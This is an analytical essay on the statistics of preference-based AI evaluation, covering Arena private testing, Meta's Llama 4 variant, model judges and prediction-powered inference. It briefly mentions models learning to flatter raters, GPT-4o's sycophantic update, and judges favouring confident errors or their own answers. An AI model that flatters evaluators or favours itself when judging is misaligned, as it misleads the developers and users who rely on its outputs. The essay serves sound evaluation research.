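Suppose a team makes ten variants of its assistant, all exactly as good as the current version, and collects 100 decisive judgements on each against that version. Every variant has a true win rate of 50 percent, measured with a standard error of 5 points. On average, the highest of the ten results will be about 57.7 percent, almost 8 points above the true rate. The chance that at least one variant looks significantly better than the current version is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 percent. With 27 variants, the chance is about half.

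Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of σ_true and the measurement error has one of σ_noise, the winner's measured lead over the average variant is about

*c* × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

where *c* is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The share of this lead that comes from luck is σ_noise²/(σ_true² + σ_noise²). If both standard deviations are 5 points, the best of ten appears to lead by 10.9 points, and half of that is real. Selection still gives the developer a better model than a random pick would, but the winning score overstates the improvement.

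Reusing one set of prompts has the same effect even if the team tests only one variant at a time. After 50 equally good variants, the best result on the set would be about 61 percent. Retesting with new raters removes only part of the error. If two raters' verdicts on the same pair of answers have a correlation of 0.5, half of the noise comes from the prompts and answers. Retesting the best of ten variants with new raters and the same answers would give about 54 percent, while retesting it on new prompts would give 50 percent.

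### Learning what the raters like

Keeping prompts out of training stops a model from memorising good answers to them, but the model can still learn the raters' taste, which carries over from one prompt to the next. If raters like cheerful openings, a model trained on their earlier judgments will also open cheerfully on prompts it has never seen.

Selecting models by the comparison has a similar effect, even without any training on the verdicts. Among ten equally accurate variants, the winner is likely to be one whose tone or length the raters favour. Its lead will survive a retest on fresh prompts, because raters really do prefer it. A retest can therefore show that a variant won by luck, but not that it won by flattering the raters. Users who tried GPT-4o's sycophantic update also seemed to like it.

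### Llama 4 on Arena

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the score was slightly below that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that testers then discovered that the version on Arena was not the one Meta had released. Meta's launch text, which Willison reproduces in *llama 4*, had credited the score to "an experimental chat version".

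The experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second. With style control, it ranked fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a Meta spokesperson calls the experimental model "a chat optimized version we experimented with" and says Meta tries all types of custom variants. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, the comparison site's operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. They also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and promised to update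 their rules.

Luck can't explain a difference of thirty places. Voters probably liked the experimental version's answers, so its score may have been accurate for that model, but it misled people who thought it described the model they could download. Length and formatting seem to account for only part of the difference, since style control lowered the experimental version by just three places.

### Private variants and unequal data

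Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how much private testing took place on Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete there. From January to March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons in which they asked the unnamed models who had made them. Comparisons that include this question don't affect the scores. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They attributed another 16 to Meta on the site's ranking for image understanding, for a total of 43. These counts are estimates, because a model can be wrong about its maker.

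Private testing was common on the site. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

Developers also collect data from each variant. A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt visitors send it, but a company whose model runs elsewhere could request only 20 percent of the data on its models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models combined. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent.

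The site also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in about 34 percent of the sampled comparisons, while no model from Reka or the non-profit Allen AI exceeded about 3.4 percent. Choosing the busiest day from samples of 100 to 200 comparisons inflates these figures, but chance alone can't explain a tenfold gap.

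Old prompts are useful to developers because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent reappeared word for word in January, or 9 percent including near copies. If a developer trained a model to win 80 percent of comparisons on that 9 percent of prompts, and it still won half of the rest, its overall win rate would be 52.7 percent, a gain of about 19 points on Arena's scale.

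To test whether Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, with a different share from Arena in each. A model judge then compared their answers to ArenaHard's 500 prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
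| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which the paper reports as a 112 percent gain. The researchers take the flat MMLU score as a sign that the model learned to suit Arena without improving in general. That inference is weak, because MMLU often stays flat even when post-training makes a model much more useful. Arena data also contains answers from much stronger models, and imitating them could improve this model's answers outside Arena too. If human raters had compared answers to new prompts from another source, the results would have shown whether the model had improved in general or only on Arena.

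### How much can private testing raise a score?

The paper's most disputed claim is that testing ten variants and publishing the best raises a score by about 100 points. The figure comes from a simulation that draws the variants' true scores from a normal distribution with a mean of 1200. For the best of ten to average 100 points above the mean, the standard deviation must be about 65 points. An appendix reports a gain of only 50 points from 20 variants, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

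Measurement error is much smaller than either. The appendix calculates a standard error of 347/√*n* points for *n* votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The formula above then gives these expected gains over the average variant:

| Variants tested | Luck alone | True standard deviation of 17 points | True standard deviation of 65 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 37 |
| 10 | 10 | 28 | 100 |
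| 27 | 13 | 36 | 131 |
| 50 | 14 | 41 | 147 |

The 17-point column is based on Frick and colleagues' nine variants of one Llama model, whose true scores had about that spread. The ten versions in *RSI Arena* covered 365 points, but ten different AI agents had trained them. A gain of 20 to 40 points is therefore more plausible than 100 for one company's final candidates.

A larger spread also makes more of the gain real. With a standard deviation of 65 points, luck accounts for about 1 of the 100 points, and the other 99 reflect voters' preference for the chosen variant over the average one. Nearly identical variants gain little more than the amount due to luck, shown in the second column, so The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims* can't be right when it reports that ten entries could gain around 100 points even when they barely differed.

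Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The first pair shows that a developer can climb several places by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score, though neither pair shows how large the gain usually is.

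### Arena's reply

LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise a score by only about 11 points. That is close to the 14 points in the table, so the two sides hardly disagree about the effect of luck. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

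The arithmetic supports this objection but doesn't settle whether the ranking is fair. A company that tests 27 variants will tend to publish a higher score than an equally capable company that tests one, and readers who don't know how many variants each company tested may attribute the difference to better research.

LMArena also answered the paper's other claims:

| Claim | Answer | Assessment |
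|---|---|---|
| Large companies get preferential private testing | Any company may test as many variants as capacity allows, and Cohere had tested nine since January, including vision models | The rule was equal, but the researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories |
| The policy was unstated | Rules for unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024 | Rules existed, but the operators promised to state explicitly in a future version that several variants are allowed |
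| Identical models get different scores | The scores of 1069 (± 27) and about 1054 (± 20) are within the expected error | Correct, though a developer can still publish the higher one |
| Arena data brings a gain of 112 percent | ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human votes | Correct, and the gain with human voters is unknown |
| Open-source models get under 9 percent of the data | Open models get 40.9 percent | The larger figure includes open-weight models, and the paper's own figures for both kinds add up to 39 percent |
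| Some models appear far more often | The site shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience | A reasonable motive, but those models' developers still receive more data |

The operators first responded on X that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that this misses the main point, because a company can test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished.

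The operators also argue that the effect of luck disappears as new votes arrive. It does, but how quickly depends on the number of new votes. If the site combines 3,000 votes from before release with 2,000 new ones, 60 percent of the inflation in the score remains. Calculating the public score from new votes alone would remove the inflation immediately.

### Which rules changed?

LMSYS's original policy (2024) already limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use. After the dispute, LMArena stated in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* that every provider may test several variants before release, and promised a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models hardly appeared in comparisons any more, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Because visitors' prompts change, a retired model's score may reflect how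 it handled an older mix of requests. The share of prompts in Russian, for example, rose from 1 percent in April 2023 to 15.7 percent in December 2024.

Under its policy of April 30, 2026, Arena marks a score as preliminary if it collected the votes before the model's release, and removes the mark once it has enough new votes. A company must keep a newly launched model available for at least 30 days or lose its place in the ranking. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

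Developers still have an incentive to search for a high score among unreleased models. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies may test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed limit, such as three variants at a time, and for every score to be published permanently. A limit of three would keep the gain from luck to about 5 points at 3,000 votes.

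### Benchmarks have similar problems

Selecting variants by a benchmark also favors lucky ones. If ten equally good variants each answer about 60 percent of 1,000 questions correctly, the best score will be up to 2.4 points too high, but usually less because all the variants answer the same questions.

Benchmark answers can also leak into training data. A model that can solve 60 percent of a test's questions scores 64 percent if it has memorised the answers to 10 percent of the rest. Lambert suspects that such a leak explains why the Qwen models' scores rose after training with random rewards. A preference comparison has no answer key to leak, and an evaluator can easily replace its prompts.

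Companies can also report benchmark results selectively, and Llama 4 is again an example. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that "results were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him telling the Financial Times that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

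The effect can be large even if every published score is accurate. Suppose one variant scores 80 percent in mathematics and 60 in code, while another scores 60 and 80. If the company publishes the better result on each test, it appears to have a model that scores 80 on both, but no such model is available to customers. Outsiders can expose this more easily than a misleading preference score, because anyone with the released model can rerun a public benchmark without recruiting voters.

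### Safeguards

The most effective protection against luck is to choose the winner on one set of prompts and measure it on another. A team could screen ten variants with 100 judgements each, then collect 263 more for the winner on fresh prompts, for a total of 1,263. Those 263 are enough to confirm a 60 percent win rate with 90 percent power. Testing all ten variants on one set, with a threshold strict enough to allow for ten attempts, would take about 418 judgements each, or 4,180 in total.

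The final test can't identify a good variant that the screening has already eliminated. If one variant has a true win rate of 60 percent and the other nine are no better than the current version, screening with 100 judgements per variant will rank the best one first only about two times in three. A team that can collect more judgements should add them to the screening.

The team should use the final set only once. If it tests a new candidate each time the last one fails, it is selecting on that set. After five candidates that are no better than the current version, there is a 12 percent chance that at least one has passed by luck. Cohere's reused set of 800 prompts is therefore better suited to screening candidates than to making the final decision. Prompts on Arena repeat, so a recent date doesn't guarantee that a prompt is new, and the team should search its training data for close copies.

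Publishing the results of every variant lets readers estimate how much of the winner's lead is luck. Suppose ten win rates have a standard deviation of 7 points and each has a standard error of 5. The variance of the true win rates is then about 49 − 25 = 24, roughly half of the total, so a winner 10 points above the average is probably only about 5 points better than average. For Frick and colleagues' nine variants, the same correction reduces the best variant's lead over the average from 26 points to about 24. A company that wants to keep unreleased models secret can at least state how many it tested.

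Raters who played no part in training can reveal whether the model has learned preferences particular to the original raters. OpenAI hired new contractors for this check on InstructGPT. New raters may still miss the same errors as the original ones, so the developer also needs to check the selected model's answers separately.

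## Can a model judge stand in for the human raters?

A model judge can replace human raters when two models differ clearly, or when the judge only has to apply fixed criteria. It can't settle a close comparison alone, because its errors often favour one kind of answer, and collecting more verdicts doesn't cancel them out. Its main advantage is price. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports costs of $0.25 to $4.16 for 1,000 verdicts, which is about what a single human judgement was estimated earlier to cost ($3.25).

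### Prompted judges and reward models

The simplest judge is an ordinary language model with an instruction. A program gives it the prompt and both answers and asks which is better. In JudgeArena's default version, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program converts the two scores into a probability:

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3 × (score of B − score of A)))

Scores of 6 for A and 8 for B give B a 65 percent chance.

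A reward model usually takes one answer at a time and outputs a score. It is trained on human judgements to widen the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Its scores reflect the preferences of the people whose votes trained it, and a developer can't simply instruct it to judge accuracy instead. With a prompted judge, the developer can give that instruction and also supply a correct answer for comparison.

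The judge's prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Frick and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers from the same model, one verifiably right and one wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 picked the right answer 68 percent of the time with ArenaHard's prompt, which has the judge write its own answer first, but only 59 percent with a prompt from the Alpaca project. The best reward model scored 69 percent.

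### The early evidence

GPT-4 seemed to agree with people about as often as people agreed with each other in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 questions, and GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with a person 66 percent of the time, and two people agreed 63 percent of the time. Without ties, the figures were 85 and 81 percent, but these leave out about a third of the comparisons, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places.

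The models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no post-training, to GPT-4 itself. Agreement was about 70 percent for the most evenly matched pairs of models and nearly 100 percent for the most unequal, so the average of 85 percent depends on how many easy pairs the test contained. A developer comparing two versions of one assistant can expect agreement closer to 70 percent.

The study also documented errors that a developer can reduce. When both answers came from the same model, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after their order was swapped 65 percent of the time, and Claude v1 did so 24 percent of the time. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran every comparison in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. In a small test on mathematics, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes to problems that it could solve. When it wrote its own solution first and used that as a reference,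 the failures fell to 3 of 20.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on rankings

A judge can be wrong about many single pairs and still identify the better model. Suppose people prefer a new version to the old one in 48 percent of decisive judgements, and two judges evaluate the same pairs:

| The judge's errors | Agreement with people | New version's win rate | Version the judge puts ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
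| 30% of verdicts, at random | 70% | 49.2% | Old, correctly |
| 5% of verdicts, all in favour of the new version | 95% | 53.0% | New, wrongly |

Random errors shrink the margin from 2 points to 0.8, so confirming it takes about 41,100 verdicts instead of 6,570. At JudgeArena's lowest price, 41,100 verdicts cost about $10, plus the cost of generating the answers. Collecting more verdicts would not correct the errors of the judge that agrees with people 95 percent of the time.

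A judge's bias doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every model. If a judge adds 5 points to the win rate of each of ten variants against a competitor, the variants stay in the right order, though their win rates against the competitor are too high. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge's agreement rate is *r*, its bias can be as large as 1 − *r* in either direction. A judge with 85 percent agreement could therefore overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so their order is guaranteed only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

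They also describe a case in which the judge reverses the whole ranking. Suppose a judge marks several models on true-or-false questions, using its own answers as the key. Every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right, plus some the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model receives the lowest score.

Tests of current judges on ordinary chat prompts show weak agreement on pairs alongside moderate agreement on rankings. Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with votes on 20 popular Arena models, using Cohen's kappa:

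κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Their seven judges with tuned prompts, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, had kappas between 0.11 and 0.17. If every verdict were a win or a loss and both were equally common, a kappa of 0.17 would mean that the judge agreed with the voters on 58.5 percent of pairs. The judges' rankings had rank correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with the voters' rankings, with wide intervals. For Google's Gemma 4, which had one of the two highest kappas and the lowest price, the interval ran from 0.36 to 0.91.

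Some of this disagreement comes from the voters. When the researchers judged 200 of the prompts themselves, their kappa was 0.2, slightly higher than any judge's in the published results. Under the same assumptions, that is about 60 percent agreement, which is how often two people would agree if each independently disagreed with the majority 28 percent of the time. A judge that always chose the majority's preference would then match a single voter on only 72 percent of pairs.

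### Arena's AutoEval

In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model to rank a new model before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained the reward model on millions of its visitors' votes. For each new model, AutoEval then works as follows:

1. It samples real prompts and answers from Arena's live comparisons.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and each of its answers replaces one of the two originals.
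3. The reward model scores both answers and turns the difference into a fractional vote. Scores of 1.2 and 0.8, for example, give the first answer about 60 percent of a vote.
4. Arena combines these fractional votes with people's votes on the other models and calculates scores in the usual way.

The whole process takes less than an hour. Arena labels the result as an AutoEval score and updates it once enough people have voted.

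To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and scored every model released afterwards. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. In pairwise comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better one over 90 percent of the time when their scores differed by more than 10 points, and every time when the gap exceeded 15. Neither AutoEval nor live voting could separate models within 5 points of each other.

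Testing on later models is fair because the reward model can't have learned the votes on them. But these are Arena's figures for its own product, and a high rank correlation over dozens of models is again weak evidence about close pairs. The head-to-head results are more useful. Confirming a 10-point gap takes about 12,700 direct votes, so accuracy above 90 percent on pairs with larger gaps is impressive if it holds up. It still leaves many important pairs undecided, such as the first two models in the November 2026 ranking.

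Arena says its text reward model predicts votes 8 to 10 percent more accurately than prompted judges such as GPT-5. A judge that predicts votes accurately also reproduces voters' tendency to favor confident errors, so AutoEval's agreement with the votes is not evidence that the preferred model is more truthful.

AutoEval also relies on the reward model treating a new model's answers as it treated older ones. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, state this kind of assumption explicitly. They combine past human votes with judges' verdicts, using the formula

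judge's log-odds for the new model = *c* × (gap in human scores) + bias from visible features

where *c* is the judge's sensitivity to the differences people care about, and the features include length and formatting. Suppose past votes show that *c* is 0.5 and that the new model's longer answers add 0.3. If the judge gives the new model a 55 percent win rate, its log-odds are 0.2, so the human gap is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = −0.2. People would then be expected to prefer the new model only 45 percent of the time.

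The method fails if the new model has a trait that the features don't capture, or writes in a way that earlier models never did. A new form of flattery could meet both conditions. The past human votes also limit precision, because extra judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the human scores.

### Judges that reward style

The strongest criticism of model judges is that their scores can rise while a model becomes less knowledgeable. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. They took versions of Llama 3 8B that had already been fine-tuned on one of three datasets and trained each further on preference data. The table gives the change in points:

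| First dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Win rate with ArenaHard's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The judge favoured all three changes, although knowledge scores fell each time. The differences in instruction following were within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only for Magpie.

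Feuer and colleagues then altered the answers of the highest-scoring model. Its score fell by 13 percent when they changed one important fact in each answer, by 63 percent when they shortened the answers, and by 96 percent when they made them sarcastic. The changes are hard to compare, since one wrong fact affects a single sentence and sarcasm affects the whole answer. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is also a small model by today's standards. Still, a judge that barely penalises a deliberate error in every answer is unsuitable for measuring accuracy.

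When the researchers asked judges to rate several qualities separately, style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.88 for correctness. But the same judge gave all the ratings, and a good overall impression can raise all of them, so the correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts.

These results don't show that the judge departs from human preferences. Across eight strong models, ArenaHard's scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's human votes, but only at 0.40 with HELM, Stanford's collection of fixed tests. The human votes themselves correlated at 0.68 with HELM. With eight models, a correlation below about 0.71 could be due to chance, so the difference between 0.40 and 0.68 is weak evidence that the judge gave less weight to substance than people did. The study, which the company Arthur AI sponsored, also used only one judge-based benchmark.

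### Do judges favour their own answers?

A developer that uses its own model as the judge may get an inflated result. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave itself a win rate 25 percent higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

Measuring this bias is difficult because a strong judge's own answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted reference score from the score the judge gives its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for the possibility that a judge chooses its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard for it. Suppose a judge chooses its own wrong answers 40 percent of the time, and the wrong answers of an equally capable model 35 percent of the time on the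 same questions. Only the 5-point difference is evidence that it favours itself.

The bias may extend to other models from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that found this favouritism even when judges had detailed marking criteria. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of legal research agents, reports no such leniency, on the grounds that each judge agreed least with experts when marking models from its own company. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because low agreement alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were harsh or lenient.

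A judge from a third company is safer for comparing an assistant with a competitor's, because a judge may favour models from its own family. When the comparison is between two versions of one assistant, any such favouritism applies to both and may largely cancel out. Using many judges also dilutes the influence of each. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 66 models judge each other and report a correlation of up to 97 percent with human judgements. However, a panel doesn't remove a preference that all its members share, such as one for long answers.

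### Fixed criteria make judging easier

Current judges do much better when they check answers against stated criteria than when they predict which answer someone will like. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sorted factual answers into three categories and agreed with graduate annotators on 90 to 93 percent of them. It scored all four tested models 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points higher than the annotators did. The excess was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol itself, but it differed little between models, so the ranking matched the annotators'.

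The direction of a judge's errors can matter more than their number. *Legal Research Bench* chose GPT-5.4 as its judge even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa, 0.726 against 0.715. Gemini wrongly failed about three items for every one it wrongly passed, while GPT-5.4's errors were nearly balanced. An answer had to satisfy every item to pass, so a consistently strict judge would have failed many good answers.

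Results are worse for whole pieces of work. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), experts who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72 percent. With so few comparisons, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

A judge's scores can show which verdicts need a human check. In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a study of scientific question answering, Gemini's verdicts matched people's on 11 of 22 decisive pairs when its scores for the two answers were within 2 points, and on 38 of 39 when the scores were further apart. A developer could accept the verdicts with a wide score gap and send the close ones to people. Discarding the close pairs would be a mistake, because one model may do better on those prompts than on the rest.

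### Correcting the judge with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines many automated verdicts with a small number of human ones. The judge evaluates a large set of *N* prompts. People and the judge both evaluate a separate random sample of *n* prompts from the same source. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, describe a general version, which for a win rate becomes

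estimate = people's average on *n* prompts + λ × (judge's average on *N* prompts − judge's average on *n* prompts)

The judge has no influence at λ = 0, while λ = 1 gives the original method, which takes the judge's average on the large set and corrects it by the average difference between people and the judge on the small set. For any fixed λ, the estimate has no systematic error, even if the judge is badly biased, because the same bias appears in both of the judge's averages and cancels out.

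Suppose a judge compares two versions of an assistant on 10,000 prompts and gives the new one a win rate of 58 percent. On another 500 prompts, the judge gives it 57 percent and people give it 52 percent. The judge and the people agree on 405 of the 500 pairs. Of the other 95, only the judge favours the new version on 60, and only the people favour it on 35. With λ = 1, the estimate is 52 + (58 − 57) = 53 percent. The estimate rises by a point because the judge's win rate is a point higher on the large sample, which suggests that the 500 prompts were slightly unfavourable to the new version.

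The most precise estimate uses

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(judge))

Here the covariance is 0.154 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.245, so λ is about 0.6:

| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 58.0% | 57.0–59.0% |
| People alone, 500 prompts | 52.0% | 47.6–56.4% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 53.0% | 49.1–56.9% |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 52.6% | 49.1–56.1% |

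The judge alone gives a precise answer that is very probably wrong. The best combined estimate is as precise as one from about 790 human judgements, so the judge's 10,500 verdicts save the developer from collecting about 290 of them. At $3.25 each, those would cost around $940, while the automated judging costs a few dollars. The combined estimate still doesn't show which version people prefer, because its interval includes 50 percent.

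The 500 prompts must be a random sample. If people judge only short answers because they are quicker to read, the correction may not apply to long ones. Xu and Sun also point out that gains from the adjustable version are often small in practice. They propose using the judge's verdicts only where they are informative, which could help if, for example, a judge evaluates summaries well but code poorly.

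### Why the saving is limited

With unlimited automated verdicts, this method multiplies the value of each human judgement by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.62, so 500 human judgements could never be worth more than about 814. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method can do better when verdicts are binary, the human sample is random and the method uses nothing but the verdicts.

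They also proved that the factor is at most two when the judge's agreement with the human verdicts is at least 50 percent but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. Suppose experts would approve 90 percent of a model's answers and the judge agrees with them 90 percent of the time. Even if the judge catches every bad answer, it must also reject an equal number of good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44, and with the judge's help 100 expert judgements are worth at most 180. This case is common at the frontier because developers hope to build models that are better than their judges.

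The condition rarely holds in a close preference comparison. With a win rate of 52 percent, even a mediocre judge's agreement rate exceeds the model's score, so the factor-of-two theorem doesn't apply, though the general formula still does. When wins and losses are about equally common and the judge's errors are balanced, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so the judge must agree with human raters about 85 percent of the time to double the effective number of human judgements. If individual raters depart from the majority view 18 percent of the time, as estimated earlier, even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with them on only 82 percent of pairs, which limits the factor to about 1.7. For current judges on Arena prompts, a kappa of 0.17 would reduce the number of human judgements needed by only about 3 percent.

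High agreement between a model judge and human experts doesn't guarantee that the judge will save any human rating work. If experts approve 95 percent of answers, a judge that approved 95 percent at random would agree with them 90.5 percent of the time while providing no information about which answers they approve.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the factor stayed below two when GPT-4 judged answers to MT-Bench. On MMLU, with right-or-wrong verdicts, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a reference solution. A judge that makes half as many errors as the evaluated model could raise the limit to four.

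AutoEval ranks a new model without any human votes on it by assuming that what the reward model learned from earlier models also holds for the new one. Testing that assumption requires new human votes.

### Dividing the work

A model judge is most useful early in development, when a team has many variants and wants to discard the poor ones. Comparing ten variants with the current version, using 1,000 prompts per variant, costs between $2.50 and about $42 at JudgeArena's prices, against $32,500 for human raters. If the judge has a record of picking the right version when the gap is large, the team can act on large gaps without using human raters.

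Using the same judge to choose the final winner is riskier. Suppose the true win rates of ten variants have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's bias varies between them with a standard deviation of 4. Even without random error, the variant the judge scores highest will appear to lead the average variant by about 6.9 points. Only about 1.4 of those points are real, and a retest with the same judge would not reveal that the rest come from bias. The team should therefore send several of the best variants to human raters, not just the top one.

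Human raters are also necessary when the developer trained the model with the same judge or a similar one, as DeepSeek did with R1. They are needed too when a new version behaves in a way unfamiliar to the judge, or when the developer wants to know how a particular group of customers will react. Before trusting a judge with any of these decisions, a team can compare its verdicts with a few hundred human ones on the team's own prompts, and check which version the judge favours when it disagrees with the human raters.
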